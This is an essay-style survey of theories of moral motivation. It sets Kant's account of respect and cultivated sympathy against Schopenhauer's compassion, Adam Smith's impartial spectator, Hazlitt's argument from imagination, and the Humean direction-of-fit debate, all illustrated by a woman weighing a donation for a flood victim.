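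In *Kant and Hutcheson on the Psychology of Moral Motivation*, Walschots (2024) says that most scholars have since moved towards some version of affectivism because of students' notes from Kant's lectures. Kant taught that the mind has separate powers of cognition, feeling and desire, and that they work in that order when a person acts. Pleasure signals that something agrees with the conditions of a being's life, and so prompts a desire for it. In the moral case, the woman first recognises that she ought to help. This recognition causes respect, which causes a desire to help. On Kant's view, she can still decide not to act on that desire, because a motive impels people without forcing them.

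Walschots stresses that this desire is new. Hutcheson thought that every action stems from one of two natural desires, for one's own good or for the good of others. On this view, reason could work out how to satisfy these desires but could not add a third. Kant held that reason can create a new desire. If this is right, Kant accepted half of the Humean theory of motivation. He agreed that an action needs a desire, but held that the desire can come from the person's recognition of what she ought to do.

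The philanthropist has lost his sympathy but still has respect, so he isn't acting without feeling. Kant could accept a Humean's claim that some calm desire moves him, but they would disagree about where the desire came from. Hume would trace it to the man's upbringing or to his dislike of being worse than other people, while Kant would trace it to his recognition of the duty. The man would do the same things on either account, so we can't tell from the story alone which of them is right.

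### Sympathy as a duty

In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant seems to take back some of what he had said about sympathy. Under a heading that Mary Gregor translates as "Sympathetic feeling is generally a duty", he distinguishes two ways of sharing feelings. In the first, feelings spread between people naturally, like warmth or an infectious disease. This is close to what psychologists now call emotional contagion, and nobody has a duty to undergo it. The second is a capacity and a will to share in what others feel. It is free and depends on practical reason, and people have a duty to exercise it.

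Kant thought that people ought to take an active, sympathetic part in others' fate, though they have no duty simply to suffer because others are suffering. To take such a part, he argued, they should cultivate their natural compassion. They should therefore seek out the places where the poor live, and not avoid sickrooms and debtors' prisons to spare themselves painful feelings. In his view, nature has given people compassion to do what the thought of duty would not accomplish alone.

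The philanthropist managed on duty alone, so it is puzzling that duty should need any help. In the translation that Paytas uses, compassion does what duty alone "might not" accomplish, which suggests that compassion is only a backup. Vilhauer changes this to "would not", which suggests that duty alone always falls short in some way. Interpreters who prefer the weaker claim exclude sympathy from the moral motive and treat respect alone as that motive.

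One option is to treat sympathy as a substitute for duty in people whose sense of duty is still weak. Kant describes compassion this way in his *Anthropology* (1798), as a temporary guide until reason is strong enough to take over. A woman who knows that she usually ignores reports of disasters might cultivate her compassion for the days when duty won't move her. Marcia Baron objects that someone who looks for extra motives is already treating duty as an insufficient reason, which Kant condemned as impurity of will. Paytas replies that such a person may simply be realistic about her future lapses, since Kant thought that nobody is perfectly virtuous. His own objection is that, on this view, sympathy would matter less as a person became more virtuous.

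Paytas proposes that sympathy matters because people who need help also need sympathy. His example is a neighbour whose spouse has died in an accident. She will be grateful if someone brings her a meal out of duty, but if everyone who helps her feels nothing for her, she will be as lonely as before. For Paytas, duty is always enough to make a person try to help, but without sympathy the attempt may fail. He finds support in the *Groundwork*, where Kant says that the man who refuses to help others may himself need their "love and sympathy", and does not mention money. This is convincing about grief, but it gives the woman who donates no reason to feel anything for the child, who will drink the water either way and never find out how she felt.

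Hildebrand goes further in separating sympathy from feeling. He thinks Kantian sympathy is a cognitive virtue, a skill in understanding how others are faring so as to act for their good. Sharing their feelings often helps, but a person who understands them without doing so has fulfilled the duty. On this reading, people should visit sickrooms mainly to learn what the sick need. Hildebrand considers this view closer to Adam Smith's, which bases sympathy on imagination, than to Hume's. He notes that Kant admired Smith and knew his book on the moral sentiments.

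The best evidence for Hildebrand's view is Kant's remark about a Stoic sage who wants a friend so that he can rescue him, but who says "what is it to me?" when he can't help. Kant called this way of thinking sublime. He explained that if the sage let himself catch his friend's pain, two people would suffer instead of one, and there cannot be a duty to increase the ills in the world. Kant could hardly have written this if he thought sharing a friend's suffering had value in itself.

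### Vilhauer on rational sympathy

In *‘Reason’s Sympathy’ and its Foundations in Productive Imagination*, Vilhauer argues that Kant made sympathy part of the moral motive. In five texts spanning more than twenty years, he finds a distinction between natural sympathy, which happens to people, and rational sympathy, which they direct. Both depend on imagination. In natural sympathy, the imagination follows a person's inclinations. In rational sympathy, she deliberately takes up someone else's point of view, fills in the details from what that person tells her, and comes to have similar feelings. According to Vilhauer, Kant described taking another's point of view as a skill that people acquire by practice. Because they can control what they imagine, and through it what they feel, a duty to sympathise makes sense.

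The skill can correct the bias of natural sympathy as well as its violence. In Kant's lectures, a nobleman readily feels for a starving poor man, because anyone can imagine hunger, but doesn't notice the man's humiliation, because it hasn't occurred to him that such a man could want more than to stay alive. To sympathise correctly, the nobleman would have to listen to the poor man and then recall times when people treated his own opinions as worthless.

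Vilhauer thinks that duty needs this kind of sympathy because Kant required people to adopt one another's ends, not merely promote them. His example is a neighbour called Abby, who wants to build an annex to her ant farm. Someone might glue boards for her because he wants material for a funny story about her or a reputation for neighbourliness. He would be promoting her end for the sake of his own. Vilhauer says the same of a man who helps her out of respect for the moral law, because he wants to do his duty, which is not Abby's end.

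Respect can't make the man want the annex as Abby does, since morality permits ant farms but gives nobody a reason to want one. Abby wants hers because of feelings that other people may not share. But suppose she tells him that she grew up in an abusive home, where she was sometimes locked in a closet all day with only the ants for company. If he imagines being that child, he may come to feel something like her affection for ants, and then the annex will matter to him too. If she wants to build it herself, he should still let her, and perhaps bring her a glass of iced tea.

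On this reading the Stoic is less cold than he sounds. Lara Denis points out that Kant distinguished frigidity, which is a lack of love, from cold-bloodedness, which is love that does not overwhelm the person who feels it. Vilhauer agrees that the Stoic refuses only to be overwhelmed. He suggests that the philanthropist may also have kept his rational sympathy when grief destroyed the natural kind, though he admits that this doesn't fit everything in the *Groundwork* comfortably. This suggestion would also undermine Kant's example, which was supposed to show what a man can do from duty when his sympathy has gone.

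Vilhauer explains Kant's heading about sympathetic feeling, and his remark that duty alone would not accomplish everything, better than Hildebrand does. But Hildebrand's reading of the Stoic is more natural. Kant may not have had a single settled view.

If Vilhauer is right that helping from respect is only a way of promoting someone's end, then the philanthropist doesn't act for other people's sake and lacks moral concern. Some dutiful people do seem to be like this. Paytas imagines a cold man who offers to do an elderly neighbour's laundry because he has passed up too many chances to help lately. That man is thinking about his own record. But the duty is to make other people's happiness one's end, and someone can recognise that duty by seeing that the neighbour matters. He can then want her laundry done because it would make her life easier. Similarly, a man could want Abby to have her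 annex because she cares about it, without caring about ants himself. Vilhauer would say, correctly, that his end still differs from hers, but he has that end for her sake.

The difference between the two readings matters little for the woman's donation, since she can know that a thirsty child wants water without sharing the child's feelings. It would matter more to a relief worker who has to find out what the child's family want once they are safe.

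### Schopenhauer's objection

Arthur Schopenhauer (1788–1860) thought Kant had identified the wrong moral motive. Cartwright (2008), in *Compassion and Solidarity with Sufferers*, notes that Schopenhauer kept Kant's view that self-interested actions have no moral worth. Schopenhauer also conceded that much of what people admire as morality is really egoism. But in his essay on the basis of morality, he argued that compassion is the only motive that takes people beyond their own interests.

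Schopenhauer's main complaint was that Kant tried to build a moral law from abstract concepts alone, because he wanted it to owe nothing to experience. But a man who cares only about his own interests has no reason to look for a law that would restrict them. Something must first move him to look, and Schopenhauer thought that this would be the real source of morality. A moral motive must also be strong enough to defeat egoism, and he thought Kant's concepts would be about as useful for that as a syringe against a great fire.

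The second part of this complaint is unfair to Kant, who thought the moral law moves people by producing a feeling of respect, and who in his later work also wanted them to cultivate the compassion they already have. A Kantian can answer the first part by denying that anyone has to go looking for the law. In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant called awareness of it a "fact of reason" that forces itself on people. Schopenhauer knew the phrase but thought Kant had no right to it, because if people simply find this awareness in themselves, it is a fact of experience. Kant would have said that reason can make people aware of something without the senses, but that is the point in dispute.

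Schopenhauer's account depends on thought more than his attack suggests. He believed compassion comes from an insight that all beings are ultimately one, so the sufferer is not really separate from the person who pities him. It is no easier to believe that the woman has grasped this unity than that the moral law has humbled her.

Kant left the origin of respect unexplained. Ware defends him by pointing out that a sceptic who says reason can't produce a feeling is also claiming to know something that, on Kant's view, nobody can know. This shows at most that respect is possible, not that it often moves anyone. Compassion has the advantage that most people have felt it and know it has sometimes made them help.

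Pessis (2024), in *Sobre el valor ético de la compasión*, concludes that compassion is necessary for ethics but not sufficient, and that making it the only moral motive is as mistaken as leaving it out. Herman's example of the onlooker gives good reason to agree that compassion is not sufficient, because the onlooker's compassion for the thief is sincere. Schopenhauer could reply that a truly compassionate man would also feel for the owner, but only the thief is in front of him.

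## Adam Smith and Hazlitt: concern for others comes from imagination

Herman's onlooker pities the thief because he sees him struggling with the loot. Adam Smith thought that an onlooker does not feel much until he knows what has happened, and that his feelings then depend on how he imagines the other person's situation. Herman's onlooker can also imagine the owner's situation, even if the owner is out of sight.

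### Changing places with the sufferer

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Smith began with the point that nobody feels another person's sensations. If a man is comfortable while his brother is on the rack, he cannot learn through his senses what his brother is suffering. He can only draw on his own sensations to imagine what he would feel in his brother's place. He then begins to feel something like his brother's pain, though more weakly, and shudders at it. Smith used "sympathy" for fellow-feeling with any passion, so a reader who is glad when the hero of a romance escapes is sympathising too.

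Smith supported this with examples of things people do without thinking. They pull back their own leg when they see someone about to be hit on the leg, and a crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and sways as he does. These examples give his claim little support, because they look more like mimicry than imagining a situation. He is more convincing about cases in which the observer and the person observed feel different things.

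Smith pointed out that a man shouting in the street is more likely to make passers-by angry with him than with his enemies. They don't know what provoked him, but they can see the danger to the people he is threatening, and they take those people's side. If feelings simply passed from one person to another, the passers-by would share his anger instead. Smith admitted that a smile or a sad face affects everyone at once, as Hume's theory predicts, but he thought this happens because the face suggests that the person has had some good or bad fortune. Even then, a stranger's sobbing mostly makes people curious, and they feel little for him until they have asked what happened.

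Smith concluded that sympathy comes less from seeing a passion than from seeing the situation that causes it. This explains why people pity those who don't feel their own misfortune. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, yet he horrifies people who see him, because they imagine being in the same state. A mother who hears her sick baby moan adds her own terror of what the illness may lead to, although the baby feels only the discomfort of the moment. People even pity the dead for lying in a cold grave and being forgotten. Hume had explained such cases by a habit of expecting grief wherever there is misfortune. Smith didn't need this habit to explain them, because on his account the observer's feeling comes from imagining the sufferer's situation. A bystander can therefore feel for Batson's unconscious accident victim in the same way as for a conscious one.

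An observer who relies on imagination may be wrong about how the other person feels. Smith called pity for the dead an illusion that comes from lodging "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies", though he thought the resulting fear of death protects society by restraining injustice. In his account of pity for a madman, the observer has to imagine losing his reason while keeping enough of it to see what he has lost, which Smith thought was perhaps impossible.

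In the flood case, this independence from the sufferer's feelings can be useful. If the child is happily splashing in dirty water, a woman who imagines the situation will still worry about disease. But she may also imagine an adult's fears and miss the child's. Smith did not separate the two kinds of imagining that Batson distinguishes. He wrote that the observer imagines what he himself would feel, but also that the observer becomes "in some measure the same person" as the sufferer.

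### The impartial spectator

Smith used the same act of imagination to explain moral judgement. He held that to approve of someone's feelings is to notice that one fully shares them. Suppose a man complains loudly about a setback, and his friend imagines being in his position. If the friend finds that he would feel much the same, he approves of the complaint. If he would feel far less, he thinks the man is weak.

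In Part III of *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Smith used imagination to explain how a person judges himself. He argued that nobody can judge his own conduct properly from his own point of view, so he imagines how it would look to somebody else. Smith wrote that when he examined his own conduct, he divided himself, "as it were, into two persons", one who acts and one who judges. The judge imagines the agent's situation as he would imagine a stranger's, and approves if he can share the agent's motives. Smith called this judge the impartial spectator, who must know the facts and have no stake in the outcome to judge fairly.

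Smith thought that people learn to examine their own character by living with others. A man who had grown up alone would not think about whether his character was good or his face handsome, because he would have no mirror for either. In society, he sees that people approve of some of his feelings and dislike others, and he begins to examine himself as they would.

If this were all, the impartial spectator would only repeat the neighbours' opinions, and would be no more help than Hume's appeal to reputation if the woman's neighbours ignored the flood. Smith answered that people want to deserve praise as well as receive it. He thought a woman who wears make-up can take little pride in compliments on her complexion. A man who has done something disgraceful still feels ashamed even if nobody will ever discover it, because he knows what people would think if they did. Smith argued that without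 this desire to deserve approval, people would learn only to pretend to be virtuous.

AdamSmithWorks' *A Brief History of the Editions of TMS* distinguishes three levels of spectator in Smith's work. The lowest is an ordinary member of the community. Above that is conscience, the impartial and well-informed spectator, to which a person can appeal if he thinks the community has misjudged him. The highest is God, whom nobody can deceive. This allows the woman to think that her neighbours are wrong about the flood. But if she learned to judge herself from those same neighbours, it is less clear where her conscience gets a better standard. Smith could reply that she learned from them to ask how things look to an informed person with nothing at stake, and that she can apply this method to the neighbours too. That is plausible where she knows something they have ignored. But if everyone she has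 ever met shares a prejudice, the spectator she imagines will probably share it too.

### The earthquake in China

Smith compared self-love to the way nearby objects look larger than distant ones. Through the small window beside his desk he could see lawns, woods and distant mountains, which seemed smaller than the room he was sitting in. He could compare them properly only by imagining himself about equally far from both. In the same way, one's own small loss looks larger than a stranger's ruin until one views both from the position of a third person with no particular connection to either.

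Smith then supposed that an earthquake had swallowed up China and everyone in it, and asked how a humane man in Europe would take the news. The man would express strong sorrow, reflect on how uncertain human life is, and perhaps speculate about the effects on European trade. Then he would return to his business or pleasures as calmly as if nothing had happened. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he would not sleep that night, but he would sleep soundly despite the deaths of a hundred million people he had never seen.

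Smith was sure that the same man would not let those hundred million people die to save his finger, and that the world had never produced anyone wicked enough to consider it. Yet the man is far more upset about his finger than about their deaths. Smith thought the "feeble spark of benevolence" in the human heart could never overcome self-love, so he concluded that the man must be restrained by something stronger, which he called reason, principle and conscience. The impartial spectator reminds the man that he is "but one of the multitude" and no better than anyone else in it, and that he would deserve everyone's hatred if he preferred his finger. Smith described the motive as a love of what is honourable and noble, and of the dignity of our own characters.

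This motive may not be moral concern. A man who spares a hundred million people so that he can respect himself seems to be thinking about himself. Smith could answer that the man first sees that their lives matter as much as his, and can respect himself only because he acts on this. The reminder that he is one of the multitude supports that answer. But Smith also wrote that neither love of our neighbour nor love of mankind moves people on such occasions, so he apparently gave self-respect a larger part than this answer allows.

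The example is also about causing deaths, and most of Smith's firmest statements are about harming others. He held, for instance, that a poor man must not steal from a rich one, even if he would gain much more than the rich man would lose. Smith did think that conscience can require sacrifices for others, as when duty demands that a soldier give up his life. But he mocked the "whining and melancholy moralists" who reproach happy people because others somewhere are miserable. He reckoned that for every person in pain or misery, twenty are at least tolerably well off, and he thought that sorrow for people we can neither serve nor hurt does nobody any good. Few Europeans of his time could have done anything for earthquake victims in China. This argument doesn't excuse the woman with the newspaper, because she can help the child by donating.

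Mordacci's *From Sympathy to Respect* finds that Smith and Kant both trace moral motivation to a feeling of respect. The resemblance is close, since Kant's respect also begins when a person sees that her own wants matter less than she had assumed. But Kant thought that any rational being with feelings would experience respect, whereas Smith thought that a man who grew up alone would never think to judge himself. Mordacci is suitably cautious, concluding only that the convergence gives some support to the idea that the two theories are compatible, at least on motivation.

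### Hazlitt's argument

Smith assumed that self-love is powerful by nature and looked for something strong enough to oppose it. William Hazlitt denied that people are naturally more concerned with their own future than with anyone else's. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Hazlitt*, he made this "metaphysical discovery" at sixteen or seventeen and took about ten more years to explain it to his own satisfaction. His book, *An Essay on the Principles of Human Action*, appeared in 1805 in an edition of 250 copies, and most people ignored it. Hazlitt later became a celebrated critic and essayist but still thought it his best work.

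His opponents thought it obvious that a man cares about his own future and strange that he should care about anyone else's. If he gives something up now for a greater benefit later, he both pays and receives. But giving it up for someone else, they said, would be like trying to quench his own thirst by handing another person a drink. Hazlitt's argument against them runs roughly as follows:

1. Every voluntary action aims at the future, because nobody can change the past or the present.
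2. The future doesn't exist yet, so future pleasures and pains cannot act on anyone's mind now.
3. A person has direct access to her own present feelings through consciousness and to her own past feelings through memory. She has nothing similar for her own future feelings.
4. So a future pleasure or pain can move her only through an idea of it, which she forms by imagination.
5. She imagines her own future feelings and other people's feelings by the same process.
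6. So self-interest is no more basic than benevolence.

Hazlitt contrasted "imagination" with sensation and memory, not with reason. He used the term to include the ordinary foresight that makes someone take an umbrella, and did not mean make-believe.

Hazlitt's main example is a child who has been burnt once and is about to fall into the fire again. The child can see the flames and remember the earlier pain, but he cannot see or remember what is about to happen. To be frightened, he has to imagine himself falling and being burnt. He is applying the idea of a pain that nobody is feeling to his future self, who so far exists only in his thoughts. Hazlitt asked why the child could not apply the same idea to another child who was about to fall in. He concluded, "I could not love myself, if I were not capable of loving others."

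Hazlitt called the mind "naturally disinterested", meaning that people want a good thing to happen, whoever benefits, once they have a clear enough idea of it, just as a magnet attracts iron once it is close enough. He did not claim that people are born kind. He thought small children ignore what is good for others because they know so little about it.

### The deity who multiplies a self

The argument first occurred to Hazlitt while reading a speech that Baron d'Holbach had written for an atheist at the Last Judgement. He wondered whether it could be virtuous to give up his own final happiness for other people's. Suppose he could save twenty people by agreeing to suffer in their place. The natural reason to refuse was that he would be the one suffering, and would bitterly regret his generosity.

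Whether the sufferer would be Hazlitt depends on what makes someone the same person over time, and John Locke had answered that memory does. On this view, if God gave some being Hazlitt's consciousness after his death, that being would be Hazlitt. But Hazlitt saw that God could just as easily give it to a hundred beings. Would they all equally be him, and would he have to look after the interests of every one? If not, how could he pick out the one whose happiness was his own concern?

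Hazlitt noticed that whether God made one such being, a hundred or none, nothing would change in the man deciding now. He concluded that the man can't already have a tie to any of them that forces him to care, and can care only because he thinks about what will happen to them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with later thought experiments about duplicated people, which led the philosopher Derek Parfit to conclude that personal identity matters less than some degree of psychological survival.

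An egoist can point out that in real life each person has only one future self. Hazlitt can accept this, since he needs the example only to show that concern for that future self isn't automatic. The example supports his third premise but does little to support the fifth, because a man might care about all hundred copies of himself and still care about nobody else.

### Does it matter whose pain it will be?

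If the woman neglects her teeth, she will feel the toothache herself next month, but she will never feel the child's thirst. This seems to give her an interest in her own future that she can't have in the child's.

Hazlitt agreed that she will feel her own toothache and not the child's thirst, but pointed out that she feels neither now. Next month's toothache can't cause her to go to the dentist today. She goes because she has an idea of the toothache, and she can have an idea of the child's thirst as well. If she says she is moved by knowing that she will become the person with the toothache, that knowledge is also an idea. Hazlitt compared people who believe in a more direct connection to their future selves to a man who walks off the end of an unfinished pier because he reasons that the built and unbuilt parts are the same pier.

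This rules out the notion that future pains can influence people in advance. A more careful egoist would say that "this will happen to me" and "this will happen to her" are both ideas, but that only the first moves anyone. Hazlitt discussed a similar objection. He replied that connecting a pain with oneself makes the idea of it more vivid, just as hearing that a long-absent friend is in the next room brings back the friend's face, but that a more vivid idea of pain wouldn't frighten people unless the idea already repelled them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people dislike pain only because they love themselves, but it doesn't show that the idea of pain repels them whoever will feel it. The woman could imagine both pains by the same process and still be indifferent to one of them.

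The egoist might also say that the woman *ought* to care about her own future pain, whether or not the thought of it moves her. Hazlitt answered in a footnote that this can only mean the thought would move her if she used her faculties properly. His reply is too quick to settle the matter. In the twentieth century, Thomas Nagel and R. M. Hare built new arguments on the comparison between other people and one's future self.

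### Why people favour themselves

Hazlitt accepted that people care more about their own future than about other people's, but he thought the difference was one of degree and that people acquire it for three reasons. They know what their own feelings are likely to be, so they can imagine them more sharply. They also spend most of their time providing for themselves, and then for their families, which gives them a habit of concern for both. Finally, memory really does connect them with their past, so they assume something similar connects them with their future.

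Hazlitt had some evidence that concern for others, like concern for one's own future, comes from imagination. People feel most for those whose feelings they know well, and for pains they have had themselves. Hazlitt had dislocated his arm as a boy, and it still twitched whenever he saw someone with an arm bound up after the same accident. People don't much fear a pain they have never had, or much pity others who suffer it. They also neglect their own future, and they would hardly need rules of prudence if concern for it came automatically.

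Hunger was a harder case for Hazlitt, because it clearly makes people want food for themselves. He explained that hunger is a present irritation, which keeps the idea of eating constantly vivid. A hungry man may at first attend to companions who need food more than he does, but eventually he can think only of his own hunger. Hazlitt could admit this without giving up his argument, which concerns only what people foresee.

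Hazlitt's explanation of selfishness is hardest to believe when someone can imagine both people's pain equally well. Suppose a doctor tells a woman that either she or the patient in the next bed will have a painful procedure tomorrow, and both have had it before. She knows what it would be like for either of them, but she will probably still hope the doctor picks the other patient. Hazlitt would attribute this to habit, and he may be right, but he shows only that selfishness could be acquired. Every adult has such habits, so it is difficult to see what could prove him wrong.

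In 1805 Hazlitt also thought that because habit had made people selfish, a contrary habit could make them less selfish. Whale (2018) explains in *Hazlitt on Identity* that he later lost much of this confidence. In *On Personal Character* (1821), Hazlitt wrote that people are born with their faults in their blood and can disguise them but never get rid of them. He now expected only moderate reform from society too. Whale reads some of this as the provocation of a disappointed radical, and Hazlitt himself said he agreed with the gloomiest implications only with a reservation. The later essays don't undermine his premises about the future. But if people can be born selfish, habit and lack of knowledge don't fully explain why they favour themselves.

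### Helping in order to feel better

Someone could accept everything Hazlitt said about imagination and still be an egoist. The French philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius (1715–1771) had argued that pity is unpleasant and that people help others to stop feeling it. On this view, the woman imagines the child's thirst, feels uncomfortable and donates to feel better.

Hazlitt asked why the child's thirst should make her uncomfortable, and concluded that she must already care about the child. This doesn't follow, because emotional contagion could make her uncomfortable even if she didn't care. A baby screaming on a train makes passengers uncomfortable whether or not they care about it.

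Hazlitt had a better argument, based on what people try to achieve. When a man pulls his hand out of a fire, the pain stops affecting him, which is what he wanted. A compassionate person is trying to end someone else's pain. If she wanted only to end her own discomfort, she could often do it with less effort, since "it is as easy to turn away from a beggar as to relieve him". Hume left it unclear why a passer-by who shares another person's distress should help when he could look away. Hazlitt's answer is that the distress is about the other person, so looking away doesn't give the passer-by what he wants.

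Many people do turn away from beggars. Hazlitt recognised a "false and bastard" kind of feeling in people who care only about how pity affects themselves, which resembles what psychologists now call personal distress. He did not explain why some people react this way and others with real compassion.

### What makes an idea move anyone

Hazlitt still had to explain why imagining the child's thirst would make the woman want to do anything. His answer was that something in "the very idea of good, or evil" naturally excites desire or aversion. So when she imagines the child's thirst, this disposition makes her want to relieve it. He therefore thought that nobody who believes her actions will make some being happy or miserable can be indifferent to the result.

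Hazlitt argued that even selfish people must already find some things good and others bad in order to want their own good. Suppose a man loved himself but had no prior liking for pleasure or dislike of pain. He would be content as long as he went on existing, and would not care whether he was comfortable or in agony.

That is persuasive, but it doesn't settle whose good the disposition makes people want. Hazlitt assumed that the disposition is impartial at first and that habit narrows it, but his opponents could say that it starts with a person's own good and habit extends it to others. Most of the facts he mentioned, such as the strength of feeling for friends and family, fit both views. Another difficulty is that a cruel person can imagine someone's suffering well and enjoy it instead of being repelled.

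Hazlitt thought that Smith had failed to explain what moves people to act. As he read Smith, the sight of someone in danger merely revives in the observer an old pain and the movements that once went with it. Hazlitt called this a game of "battledore and shuttlecock" between nerves and muscles. The description fits the crowd watching the rope dancer, but it is unfair to the rest of Smith's theory. In the China example, Smith thought something quite different from a revived pain moved people.

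Hazlitt did not refute the Humean theory of motivation either. A natural tendency to want good things and avoid bad ones looks much like a desire, and Hume included a general appetite for good and aversion to evil among the calm desires. Hume and Hazlitt disagreed about how far such a desire extends. Hume denied that people love mankind merely as such, while Hazlitt thought they could come to do so by taking an interest in people they know and imagining those they don't.

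### What imagination adds to Hume and to Kant

On Hume's account, the woman's concern depends largely on whether something such as a cry or a photograph makes the child's distress vivid to her. On Smith and Hazlitt's account, she can use her own imagination to work out from a paragraph of text what a day without clean water would be like, and feel more for the child as a result. Psychologists have since tested whether a related exercise, in which people imagine themselves helping, makes them more willing to help.

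Smith would expect less from imagining other people's suffering than Hazlitt would. Smith's humane European thinks about the earthquake in China and still sleeps well. The thought of how an impartial spectator would see him is what would stop him from sacrificing China to save his finger. Hazlitt would say that the man never formed a distinct idea of what had happened to anyone in China, and that a clearer idea would have kept him awake. Hazlitt's claim is easier to believe about one child than about a hundred million people, because nobody can imagine that many people one by one.

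Kant's argument against never helping others relies on the fact that the woman may one day need help herself. She doesn't feel that need now, so she has to imagine it before the argument can move her. If she never thinks ahead, the argument may leave her as unmoved as the newspaper does. Imagination also helps her see what the duty requires in a particular case, and Vilhauer reads Kant as already giving it this role.

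Imagining the child's need does not show the woman how much it should count. She can picture both her new kitchen and the child's thirst in detail, and Hazlitt's theory predicts only that she will act on the stronger idea. To conclude that the thirst matters more even when the kitchen attracts her more, she needs a standard such as Smith's impartial spectator or Kant's moral law.

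## Can recognising a need move someone who has no prior desire to help?

Suppose the woman applies a standard of this kind and concludes that the child's thirst matters more than her kitchen. On the Humean theory of motivation, she will donate only if she already had a desire that donating would serve, such as a desire to reduce children's suffering or to do what is right. Opponents of the theory think that recognising the need can give her a new desire.

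Someone can agree with Humeans that every intentional action needs a desire and still deny that the desire must come from an earlier one. Kant held both views, if Walschots reads him correctly.

### The direction of fit argument

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe described a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake that he can't correct by changing the list, because his shopping is supposed to match it. If the detective has written "butter", the mistake is in the notes, which are supposed to match what the man bought.

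Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in the same way, in their direction of fit. Beliefs, like the notes, are supposed to fit the world. Desires, like the list, are states that the world is supposed to fit. The contemporary philosopher Michael Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, used this difference to argue that nobody acts without a desire:

1. Having a motive for doing something involves having a goal.
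2. Having a goal is being in a state that the world is supposed to fit.
3. Only desires are states that the world is supposed to fit.
4. So having a motive always involves having a desire.

Michael Smith explained the metaphor "supposed to fit" by what beliefs and desires tend to do. A belief tends to disappear when the person sees that it is false, while a desire tends to persist when the person sees that it is unsatisfied, and disposes them to change the situation. If the woman learns that the newspaper was wrong and the child has clean water, she will stop believing that the child is thirsty. But if she wants the child to have water, learning that the child has none won't make her stop wanting that.

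Opponents usually attack the third step. They ask why a single state couldn't work in both ways, so that her belief that she ought to donate also moved her to do it. Michael Smith answered that such a state would be incoherent, because the same perception would tend both to destroy it and to preserve it. Bromwich (2009), in *Clearing conceptual space for cognitivist motivational internalism*, replies that this follows only if the belief and the goal have the same content. Someone who believes that adultery is wrong will give up the belief if she finds a decisive reason against it, but the belief disposes her to be faithful, not to make adultery wrong. Bromwich is right about this, so the idea of a belief that motivates is at least coherent.

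Michael Smith also objected that if the belief and the motive were one state, nobody could lose the motive and keep the belief. Yet some depressed people seem to go on thinking that they ought to look after their friends after losing any inclination to do so. Bromwich answers that Smith merely asserts that depression leaves moral judgement intact, and cites studies in which depressed people had irrational thoughts and an unduly negative view of themselves and their future. These findings make depression a less clear example than it looked. But they don't show that depressed people's moral beliefs have changed, because someone can be far too gloomy about her prospects and still understand that she ought to ring her mother.

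Bromwich holds that every belief, moral or not, disposes people to act. She describes a researcher, Margot, who supposedly believes that flatback turtles are endangered. When a colleague asks if she knew this, Margot shakes her head, and she is later unsurprised to read something that contradicts it. It is hard to see in what sense Margot believes it. To make the example work, however, Bromwich has to add that Margot doesn't want to deceive anyone. If Margot did, she might believe that the turtles are endangered and shake her head anyway. A Humean will say that, as in this case, what a belief leads someone to do generally depends on what she wants.

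The direction of fit argument therefore makes a fairly strong case that the woman will not act without some desire, but it doesn't explain how she got that desire. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation*, a reply published in 1987, objected that Michael Smith had missed the central issue between the two sides. In *Reason and Desire* (1988), Smith argued that both positions remain possible even if beliefs cannot be motives. A rationalist can hold that certain beliefs give rise to desires in anyone who is fully rational, and that these desires then motivate them. Decades later, Smith was still convinced that Hume was right about the nature of motivation, and he still favoured a form of moral rationalism.

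### Desires that come from reasons

In *The possibility of altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepted that every intentional action involves a desire, but he divided desires into two kinds. Unmotivated desires, such as hunger, come over people. Motivated desires result from decision and deliberation, as when a hungry man finds the fridge empty and his hunger leads him to want to go to the shop. Nagel asked "whether another desire always lies behind the motivated one", or whether recognising a reason is sometimes enough.

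Nagel thought people find the Humean theory obvious because they misunderstand why a desire is always present. If the woman donates because the child needs water, it is correct to say that she wants the child to have water. But in his view this "simply follows from the fact that these considerations motivate me", and it doesn't show that the desire helped to motivate her.

In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden objects that the woman's wanting the child to have water may follow from the description of what she did and still be one of the causes of her doing it. Similarly, it follows from the meaning of the word "son" that every son has or had parents, but parents still play a part in producing sons. Nagel's defenders can say that he meant only to show that the concepts of belief and desire allow for a belief that motivates by itself. Pigden grants this, but replies that the concept of a pig also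 allows for flying pigs, so it doesn't follow that such beliefs exist.

Pigden's objection succeeds against the claim that the desire does nothing, but it leaves Nagel's main question open, because a desire can cause an action and also have causes of its own. The woman's wish to help may make her pick up her phone, and she may have that wish only because she recognised that the child needed help. To show that this is more than a possibility, Nagel needed an example of a reason that applies to people whatever they want, and he thought prudence was one.

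### From one's own future to other people

Suppose a man knows he will be living in Rome next year and will need to speak Italian. He doesn't want to speak it now, and he doesn't much care how he will get on there. Nagel would say he has a reason to start learning now because he will have a reason to speak it then. If only present desires gave people reasons, he would have no reason to prepare until he started to care. He might even have a reason to do something today that he knew he would have a reason to undo tomorrow.

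Nagel traced prudence to the way people think of themselves as lasting through time. In this conception, the present is only one time among others, and next year will be just as real when it comes. Someone who thinks his future needs give him no reason to act now fails to think of his life this way. Hazlitt had also compared one's future self with other people, but he asked what moves people, not what they have reason to do.

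On Nagel's account, altruism has the same structure as prudence, with persons in place of times. In one of his examples, a man realises that his heel is on someone else's gouty toe. If their positions were reversed, he would dislike the pain, but he would also think that the other man had a reason to move his foot, and would resent it if he didn't. But he is only one person among others, and his pain doesn't become a reason by being his, so he has to accept that the other man's pain gives him a reason to move his own foot. If he sees no such reason, Nagel argues, he doesn't fully recognise that other people are as real as he is.

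This is still a claim about reasons, and Nagel wanted to explain action. He argued that when people judge that they have a reason to stop their own pain, the judgement already involves some readiness to act. If the man makes this judgement about himself viewed impersonally, as one of the people in the room, it must involve the same readiness to count as the same judgement. He can then make it about anyone else in the room, and so have some readiness to help without needing to feel sympathy. Nagel called this pure altruism, which *Nagel's Internalism* describes as the direct influence of one person's interest on another's action.

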